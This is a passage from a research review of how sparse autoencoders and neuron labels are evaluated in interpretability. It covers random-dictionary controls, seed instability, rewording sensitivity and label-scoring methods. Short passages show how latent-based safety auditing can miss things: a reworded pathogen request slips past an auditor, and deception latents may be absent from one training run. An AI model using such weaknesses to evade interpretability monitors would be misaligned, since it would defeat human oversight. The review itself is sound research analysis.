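| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The sparse probing result resembles the salmon result. As Korznikov and colleagues note, some of the tens of thousands of latents will line up with any given concept by chance, and the test picks the best one. Guessing scores 0.5, so the SAE with the frozen decoder achieved nearly nine-tenths of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. A good score on this test is therefore poor evidence that training found the right directions.

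The interpretability result is less damaging than it looks, because a latent's label describes when it fires, and that depends on the encoder. The version that nearly matched the trained SAE was the soft-frozen one, whose encoder was still trained. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen directions are also less random than the name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within the permitted range of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, but a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature. That is high, since two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the causal editing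 score only from 0.73 to 0.68, but even that limit allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature. The soft-frozen results therefore show that an SAE can score well with directions far from the features it is supposed to find, but not that it can do so without learning anything about those features.

The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and was at chance in sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.527. Since the score hardly separates a working SAE from a useless one, similar scores don't show that two SAEs are equally good. On layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.72, while the frozen-decoder SAE scored 0.55, close to the score expected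 from an edit that does nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the differences were larger than the variation between three training runs. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training therefore usually helps, though often only slightly. With only three runs, a non-significant difference doesn't mean that two versions are equal.

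### A synthetic test with known features

None of these comparisons shows whether an SAE has found the right features, because nobody knows what the right features are in a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation combined about 20 features, with random strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use about 20 at a time, so both numbers matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's direction was above 0.8.

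When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. However, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is largely because, with the frequencies chosen for the test, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct a lot without learning the rest.

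Uneven frequencies are only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's better recovery to its stricter rule, which allows exactly 20 active latents for each activation and leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK had no such advantage on Gemma, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one.

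This test with artificial features is the clearest evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right features. It doesn't show what share of features SAEs miss in real language models, because the artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones, and the result depends heavily on the SAE design and on how common the features are.

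### What a failed control counts against

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. If a measure gives the same score to a good SAE and a bad one, the problem is with the measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found separate problems with several standard measures. But researchers had cited good scores on the same measures as evidence that SAEs work, and if the measures can't detect a bad SAE, that evidence loses most of its value.

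Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three restricted versions alongside it and report the gap on each measure. Some researchers now run a similar check on their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a way to detect from a model's activations that it has undergone supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). With a trained SAE, the signal was about 15.9 standard deviations from what run-to-run noise would produce, compared with 16.4 when a random dictionary replaced the SAE. The researchers concluded that the signal was real but was not evidence about SAE features, and that others could detect it with less effort without training an SAE. They had also used the SAE to name the features that fine-tuning changed, and the comparison with a random dictionary could not show whether those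 names were right.

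## Whether the data single out one explanation

An explanation can pass every control test even if many others fit the network equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. For instance, if a scale shows only the combined weight of two parcels, no number of weighings will reveal what each one weighs. For neural networks, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) defines identifiability as the question of whether the model or the recovery procedure determines what researchers recover.

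### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check almost every candidate explanation. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is on. An explanation had to specify a logical procedure and the neurons that carry out each step.

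XOR has several procedures, and a single set of weights can fit more than one. An even smaller network, made up here for illustration, has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(5x₁ + 4x₂ − 4)

output = h₁ − h₂, which counts as "true" if it is above zero

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

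Reading the neurons as logic requires choosing a threshold above which each one counts as on, and different thresholds can give different readings that fit all four rows. If the thresholds are 1 for h₁ and 3 for h₂, then h₁ means "at least one input is on", h₂ means "both are on", and the output is true when the first holds and the second doesn't. If the thresholds are 2.5 and 0.5 instead, h₁ copies x₂, h₂ copies x₁, and the output is true when they differ.

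Patching can distinguish these two readings. Suppose both inputs are off, and a researcher replaces h₁ with 2, its value when only x₁ is on. The output becomes 2, which counts as true. The first reading predicts this, but the second predicts no change, because 0 and 2 are both below 2.5 and so count as off.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for every circuit in their network that computes XOR perfectly when run on its own, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They then started with two procedures for XOR and looked for sets of neurons where each would pass a patching test perfectly. They found 159 such matches, with some for each procedure, so patching didn't single out one explanation here as it does in the two-neuron example.

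These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same procedure in different places as incompatible explanations. But the two procedures that passed are different algorithms. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though not beyond four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

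A counting argument gives reason to expect the same in large models. Suppose 40 connections each add to the score that decides a model's answer. They have 2⁴⁰ subsets, about a trillion. If only a million different scores can be told apart, huge numbers of subsets must give the same one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one behaviour, assuming the model behaves roughly linearly near the inputs in question. The proof does not establish how often such alternatives would mislead a researcher. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures this in pre-trained language models from three families by testing every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would normally report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

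### Training the same sparse autoencoder twice

Researchers can't list every possible SAE dictionary for a language model, but they can train an SAE again and check whether it learns the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights.

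The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose had to match latents between SAEs before comparing them. They found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

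Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 for predicting when it fired. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. A latent with a good label may therefore not appear in another run.

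The size of the problem depends on the SAE design and how researchers count recurring latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports on 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, trained on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. A latent counts as recurring in another run if any decoder direction there has a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents recurred in nearly every run and about 10 per cent in almost none. SAEs with the older activity penalty had almost no latents in the last group, but they reconstructed the activations less well.

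The latents that seldom recurred also fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to make up for the difference in frequency.

The researchers think many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same thing. Similarly, two people can use different pairs of arrows to specify every position on a flat sheet, as long as the two arrows in each pair point in different directions. To test the idea, the researchers made artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different training runs nearly always recovered the other 80. The latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the runs still found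 much of the plane containing those features.

In GPT-2, too, the directions spanned by one run's unstable latents closely approximated those from other runs. But the shared region was much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the 768 available, so even a random region of that size would capture a good part of any set of directions. The artificial example shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but the researchers don't claim it explains all of them in real models.

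More training data makes SAEs from different runs more alike, but this takes much more data than improving the usual scores. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its latents matched the reference's by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent matched.

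Even these figures may be too high. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the two runs had started from the same random weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the latents from different runs will eventually match if four conditions hold: the runs share an objective, the samples become representative, training comes close to the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. More data helps with the second condition, but if the fourth fails, no amount of data will make the runs agree.

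### Latents that split and merge

Dictionary size also affects which latents an SAE finds. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) in a smaller SAE and three in a larger one: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It would be harmless if larger SAEs only added detail.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger SAEs can capture information that smaller ones miss. They moved latents one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the latent mostly duplicated what was already there. Among SAEs trained on GPT-2, one with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure". An SAE half that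 size had missed this feature altogether; its closest latents had a similarity of only about 0.3.

Larger SAEs also merged latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do so with only one active. The activity penalty favours the second arrangement, because one "blue square" latent adds less to the penalty than a "blue" latent and a "square" latent together.

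To look for merged latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into elements for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such elements, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the second SAE explained only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so these elements may not capture everything the "Einstein" latent represents. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and suggest trying several for each task.

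Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who has helped develop rival methods based on interventions, separates two problems with SAEs. The first is faithfulness. Forcing most latents to zero always loses some information, so greater sparsity makes the latents easier to read but less faithful to the model. The second is uniqueness, which would remain a problem even if the reconstruction were perfect. An SAE can represent a concept with one latent at strength 4 or with two latents in the same direction at strength 2 each. Both give the same reconstruction and activity penalty. Potts accepts that uniqueness can be proved under certain conditions but thinks real models are unlikely to meet them.

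### The case for a unique set of features

The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They suppose that a model builds each activation from at most K directions out of a much larger set of M. They also require that different combinations of directions give clearly different activations, which rules out duplicates like those in Potts's objection, and that the strengths of the directions vary freely within every combination of K.

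Under these conditions, any dictionary of the same size that describes the activations exactly, using at most K directions at a time, is provably the same dictionary in a different order. Every exact dictionary needs at least K directions for some activations, and one with fewer than M directions in total needs at least 2K for some activations.

In the coloured shapes example, one "blue square" latent can replace separate "blue" and "square" latents only if blue and square always occur in the same proportion. If one object is strongly blue and vaguely square, and another is the reverse, a single direction can't describe both. So whether merged latents are a serious problem depends partly on how freely the strengths of features vary in real models.

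Peng and colleagues also prove that, under similar conditions, SAEs that are too small still recover the most common features, and recover more features as their size increases. The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, again with a similarity of at least 0.7. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched.

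The theory also predicts that broad latents lost to splitting will return in larger SAEs, and some did. In the smallest SAE, one latent activated on nearly all inputs beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent activated on only 24 per cent of those beginning with "ab", because another latent activated on most of them instead. In much larger SAEs, a general "a" latent reappeared. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more latents at a time, this drop in coverage disappeared, so this kind of splitting may come from allowing too few latents at a time.

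These results make it harder to argue that SAE latents are arbitrary, but they don't show that any particular SAE has found the right ones. About 30 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents failed to persist, and embedding models may differ from models that generate text. Training can also miss true features, as it did for most of the SAE designs in Korznikov and colleagues' test with artificial features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a theorem of this kind applies to a real model only if the model meets the theorem's assumptions or someone proves that the result holds without them.

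### Small changes to the input

An explanation may also change when the input is altered in ways that hardly affect the input's meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a safety auditor who reads a model's most active latents to decide whether to block a request. The original request activates latents about culturing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the most active latents are about workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

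They tested SAEs and transcoders on models from five families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen. For each sentence, they compared the 20 most active latents before and after a rewording. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If 10 of the 20 stay the same, the index is 10/30, or 0.33.

Replacing one word with a synonym gave average scores from 0.37 to 0.79, which means about 11 to 18 of the 20 latents stayed the same. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.54, or about 5 to 14 latents. GPT-2's SAE scored lowest, and in its least stable layer only about two of the 20 remained after a full rewrite.

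This alone doesn't show that the SAE is wrong, because a faithful explanation should change if the model processes the new sentence differently. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed after 21 per cent of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff therefore also tested how closely the SAE or transcoder follows the model throughout a region of activations around a sentence. They define the faithfulness gap, δ, as the largest error in any coordinate anywhere in that region. For an SAE, this is the error in reconstructing the residual stream, and for a transcoder, the error in predicting the MLP's output.

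To see how δ can be bounded, suppose an activation h is a single number from 1 to 3, and the SAE returns 0.9h. The largest error, δ, is 0.3, at h = 3. A researcher who tries h = 2.5 finds an error of 0.25, so δ is at least 0.25. A program called a verifier finds an upper limit by calculating with whole ranges instead of single values. If it used only the ranges of h (1 to 3) and the output (0.9 to 2.7), it could prove only that the error is at most 2.1. That limit is valid but loose, because it ignores how the output depends on h. Real verifiers keep more of this information, but their limits are still usually too high.

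For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved that the gap for the layer 1 SAE was below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording caused in the residual stream. In later layers, both the proven upper limit and the errors they found were larger, so looseness in the calculation can't fully explain the higher limit. Retraining the layer 6 SAE to do well across whole regions cut the proven limit by about 90 per cent, but they could still guarantee stability for only two or three of the top 20 latents.

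The guarantee covers one layer at a time, within a region built from sampled activations at that layer. Ladner and Althoff haven't yet joined these regions into a proof for the whole model, and at layer 6 the region was about five times too small for such a proof. They also note that a faithful SAE may lack a latent for something unsafe. A small gap doesn't show that the latents are the right ones. A network that copied its input would have a gap of zero without explaining anything, and two SAEs with different latents could have the same small gap.

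### When more than one explanation is acceptable

Some competing explanations may be the same explanation in different terms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This lets researchers test whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing that algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the model's activations resemble those of its variants more closely than the other model's activations do. The score is close to 1 if this comparison can't distinguish the two models, and 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants.

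Sun and Toneva tried this on hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm scored 0.01. On a task where language models work out which person in a sentence receives something, pairs of a GPT-2 and a Pythia model scored 0.13 on average, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. A weakness of the test is that researchers must already know which parts of a model don't matter, and Sun and Toneva identified those parts using circuits that may not be unique.

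It is also harmless for several explanations to fit the data when a claim concerns only what they have in common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports claims about a region of activation space better than claims about single latents within it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes work by Bayat Makou and co-workers, who changed the inputs while keeping the task the same and found different circuits performing the same computation. A claim about the computation could still hold given that result, but not a claim that one circuit's particular connections are the mechanism. Broad components sometimes recur even between tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that the circuits for two different language tasks in GPT-2 Medium share about 78 per cent of their most important attention heads.

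Practical uses often don't need a unique explanation either, as Méloux and colleagues note. If a latent helps detect spam in new messages, it doesn't matter that another SAE would have divided the activations differently.

The problem is much more serious for claims that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers verify that it will never lie. But an auditor who finds no latent for deception in one SAE might still find one in another run. The same problem affects counting a model's features, or calling one latent the model's concept of honesty when other runs don't reproduce it. Researchers at least need to repeat the search with different seeds and dictionary sizes. One option is to pool the latents from several runs and keep those that recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that this can be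 done with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Pooling makes the remaining latents more reliable, but it can't show that the list is complete.

The same problem affects circuits offered to a regulator as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* varies seven defensible choices that researchers make when finding and testing a circuit, and traces the effect on the statement a company would file. It concludes that the evidence isn't robust to these choices. A regulator who sees only one circuit can't tell whether other reasonable choices would have supported a different statement.

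## Testing whether a description predicts when a unit fires

Whichever dictionary researchers choose, each latent still needs a label, and someone has to check that the label is accurate. Researchers usually show the label to a judge, either a person or a language model, who has no other information about the latent, and ask the judge to predict when the latent will be active. If the label is accurate, the predictions should match the latent's real activations on passages that weren't used to write the label.

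### Four ways to score a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for language models with a method called simulation. GPT-4 is given a label and a passage, and predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations across all tokens. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0). A prediction of (0, 0, 5, 0) scores a perfect 1, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, while (0, 5, 5, 0) scores 0.58.

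The project covered all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

Simulation is expensive because the judge has to make a prediction for every token. Later methods ask simpler questions.

| Method | The judge's task, given only the label | What the test can easily miss |
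|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | Rare text that fits the label but doesn't activate the unit |
| Detection | Say which passages activate the unit | Which word in the passage matters |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the highlighted words in a passage are ones that activate the unit | Whether the surrounding context matters |
| Generation | Write text that should activate the unit, which researchers then run through the model | Other text that also activates the unit |

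In the 2024 version of detection from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the judge sees five passages at a time, some that activate the latent and some that don't. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulating one token at a time costs $18,700.

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method, because each has different weaknesses. Suppose a latent fires on the word "the", but only in legal documents, and its label is just "the word 'the'". The label scores well on fuzzing, since the highlighted word in every active passage is "the", but badly on detection, because nearly every passage contains that word. When they had people rate how well 81 labels fitted passages, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection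 scores.

### Why rare units make labels look better than they are

Most latents are inactive on nearly all text. Suppose a latent is active in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and predictions based on its label are right for 95 per cent of the passages that activate it and 95 per cent of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 activate the latent, and the predictions flag 95 of them. They also flag 5 per cent of the other 99,900, or 4,995 passages. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged passages, about 2 per cent, activate the latent.

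This label would still score 95 per cent on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. For at least half of its flagged passages to be active, the label must wrongly flag no more than 1 in 1,000 inactive ones. Paulo and colleagues used 100 inactive passages per latent in their main comparisons, too few to measure such a low error rate. They also say that a typical SAE latent activates on less than 0.01 per cent of text, which is less than a tenth of the rate in this example.

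Random inactive passages also make the test too easy. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues had scored each neuron on ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If 1 passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5 per cent. The label can therefore get a perfect score almost every time, even though it is wrong about 2001.

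Huang and colleagues tested for this kind of error. They took 300 of the neuron labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8 and used a form of generation scoring, in which GPT-3.5 listed words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence. To find activity that the labels missed, they searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron. On average, 64 per cent of the sentences that fitted a label activated the neuron (the label's precision), and the label covered 50 per cent of the text that activated it (its recall). For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday" in the test sentences, and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

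Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores didn't have better precision and recall. The correlation was about −0.1, but the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a relationship hard to detect.

Some labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30 per cent of the labels from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations when precision matters.

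Labels that are too broad remain a problem in newer work on SAEs. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the labelling model is never shown "Tom" without "Hello" before it, its label will probably leave out that condition. When the researchers used text-matching rules as the correct answer, about half of their labels were almost perfect, and the rest had high recall but lower precision. They suggest testing labels on harder passages where the latent doesn't fire, such as ones with "Tom" but no "Hello".

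### Weak activations and different datasets

Labels can also be too narrow. Suppose a label fits every passage in the top tenth of a unit's activations but only half of the other active passages. Its recall is 100 per cent on the strongest examples but only 55 per cent over all active passages.

Paulo and colleagues scored labels separately on each tenth of the activation range. The labels matched fewer active passages as the activations got weaker, and the drop was larger for labels written from only the strongest examples. A test that uses only the strongest examples would not detect this drop.

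A label can also depend on which collection of text researchers search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in BERT's last layer that researchers could have confidently labeled in three different ways, depending on the dataset. Its top examples among questions from the website Quora all asked about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date, and in sentences from novels, they showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

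Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the BERT neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The researchers attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from one small neighbourhood and resemble each other. A shared theme among the top sentences therefore doesn't show that the direction represents anything.

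Scores also depend on the choice of text. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means repeating the test changes nothing, and they treat values below 0.5 as poor.

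Reliability was about zero for simulation when the only change was a new random set of examples from the same collection. On the two models, it was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. Except under fuzzing, the ten best-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores changed much less, so a researcher looking only at averages would have missed the problem.

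Rewording a label while keeping its meaning had little effect on detection scores, which had reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.93, but fuzzing scores had reliabilities of only 0.24 and 0.27. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in earlier work by Paulo and colleagues, but van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone.

These results also weaken comparisons between SAE designs. On Pythia, the choice of design accounted for less than 7 per cent of the variation in simulation scores, while the random draw of examples accounted for 59 per cent. Differences between datasets are harder to interpret, because a latent may be specific to computer code or encyclopaedia articles. But rankings also did not hold between two collections of general web text, which such specialisation can't easily explain. The experiments used a single judge and one layer of each model, so the exact figures may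 not apply elsewhere.

### High scores without reading the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a rule could score on fuzzing tests while ignoring both the label and the text. The tests came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for SAE latents, and covered 500 latents from GPT-2 small. The software that built them highlighted an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. A rule that only counted highlighted tokens reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

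The counting rule has an advantage because Chen supplied it with the number of tokens the software highlights in inactive passages. But a version without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

The language models don't seem to have relied on counting highlights. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the number and position of highlights gave no clue to the answer, the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Still, a score such as 0.84 is weaker evidence for a label when a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher. Chen doesn't claim that published rankings of latents or SAEs are wrong.

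Researchers can check whether a label matters by giving the judge the label of a different latent. Chen did this on newly built passages for 49 latents, using a commercial model called Jev. Its average simulation score was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels carried information about when the latents fired. He recommends reporting every score alongside the best result from a rule that ignores the label.

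### Judging a unit from examples alone

A label may score low because the unit has no clear pattern or because the label describes the pattern badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate these causes by leaving out the label. In their main test, a judge sees five passages with highlighted words, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

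Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges for 105 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 64 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent of the time when the active passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, so weak activations also carry information about what a latent responds to. About a third of the latents scored over 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores.

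In a variation, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different tenth of the activation range. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found the odd one out up to 51 per cent of the time, and did best when four passages had the strongest activations and one had the weakest. If latents were simple on/off detectors for one concept, it could only have guessed. For many latents, then, strong and weak activations seem to mean somewhat different things, and a single short label may not fit both.

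Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that takes less compute, which uses a small embedding model to check whether active passages resemble each other more than they resemble inactive ones. After the embedding model had some extra training for the task, the test's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human results.

These tests show whether a unit's examples have something recognisable in common, but not whether a particular label is correct. A latent that fires on a single token, as many do in transformers with random weights, would probably pass easily.

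Similar experiments with images have used many more people. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with dictionary elements in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, using 481 participants. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Someone guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time.

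| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Participants could answer correctly in the original test without noticing what the strongly activating images had in common. If all the weakly activating images showed monkeys, for example, they could pick the new image without a monkey. Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from closely related categories. The gap on ResNet50 widened from about 5 percentage points to 9. They say this only partly solved the problem.

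The experiments support the claim that people recognise dictionary elements more easily than neurons, at least in these two networks. But the dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique than SAEs. Colin and colleagues also built a separate ten-element dictionary for each neuron from the 300 images that activated it most, so the results may not carry over to one large dictionary for a whole layer. For language models, Paulo and colleagues had reported much higher label scores for SAE latents than for neurons, though newer work disputes how hard neurons are to describe.

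### Statistical guarantees for labels

None of these scores comes with an estimate of how far it might be from the result of a much larger test. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) derive limits on this error for methods that compare a unit with a fixed list of concepts and pick the closest match. Searching for a concept that fits part of a network resembles the reverse of training, which searches for a network that fits a human concept. Yan and colleagues can therefore adapt existing results about how well a model's performance on a sample carries over to new data.

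Suppose the list has C concepts, the test uses n random inputs, and closeness means accuracy, the share of inputs where the unit is on exactly when the concept is present. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every concept on the list is within

r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023. The concept that scores best in the test is then at most 2r, or about 4.6 percentage points, worse than the best concept on the list.

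The limit is much looser for some other measures, such as AUROC, when concepts are rare. AUROC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it. The corresponding formula divides the expression under the square root by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. If ρ is 0.001, r rises from 0.023 to about 0.73, which is too large to be useful for a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Reducing r to 0.023 again would take about ten million inputs.

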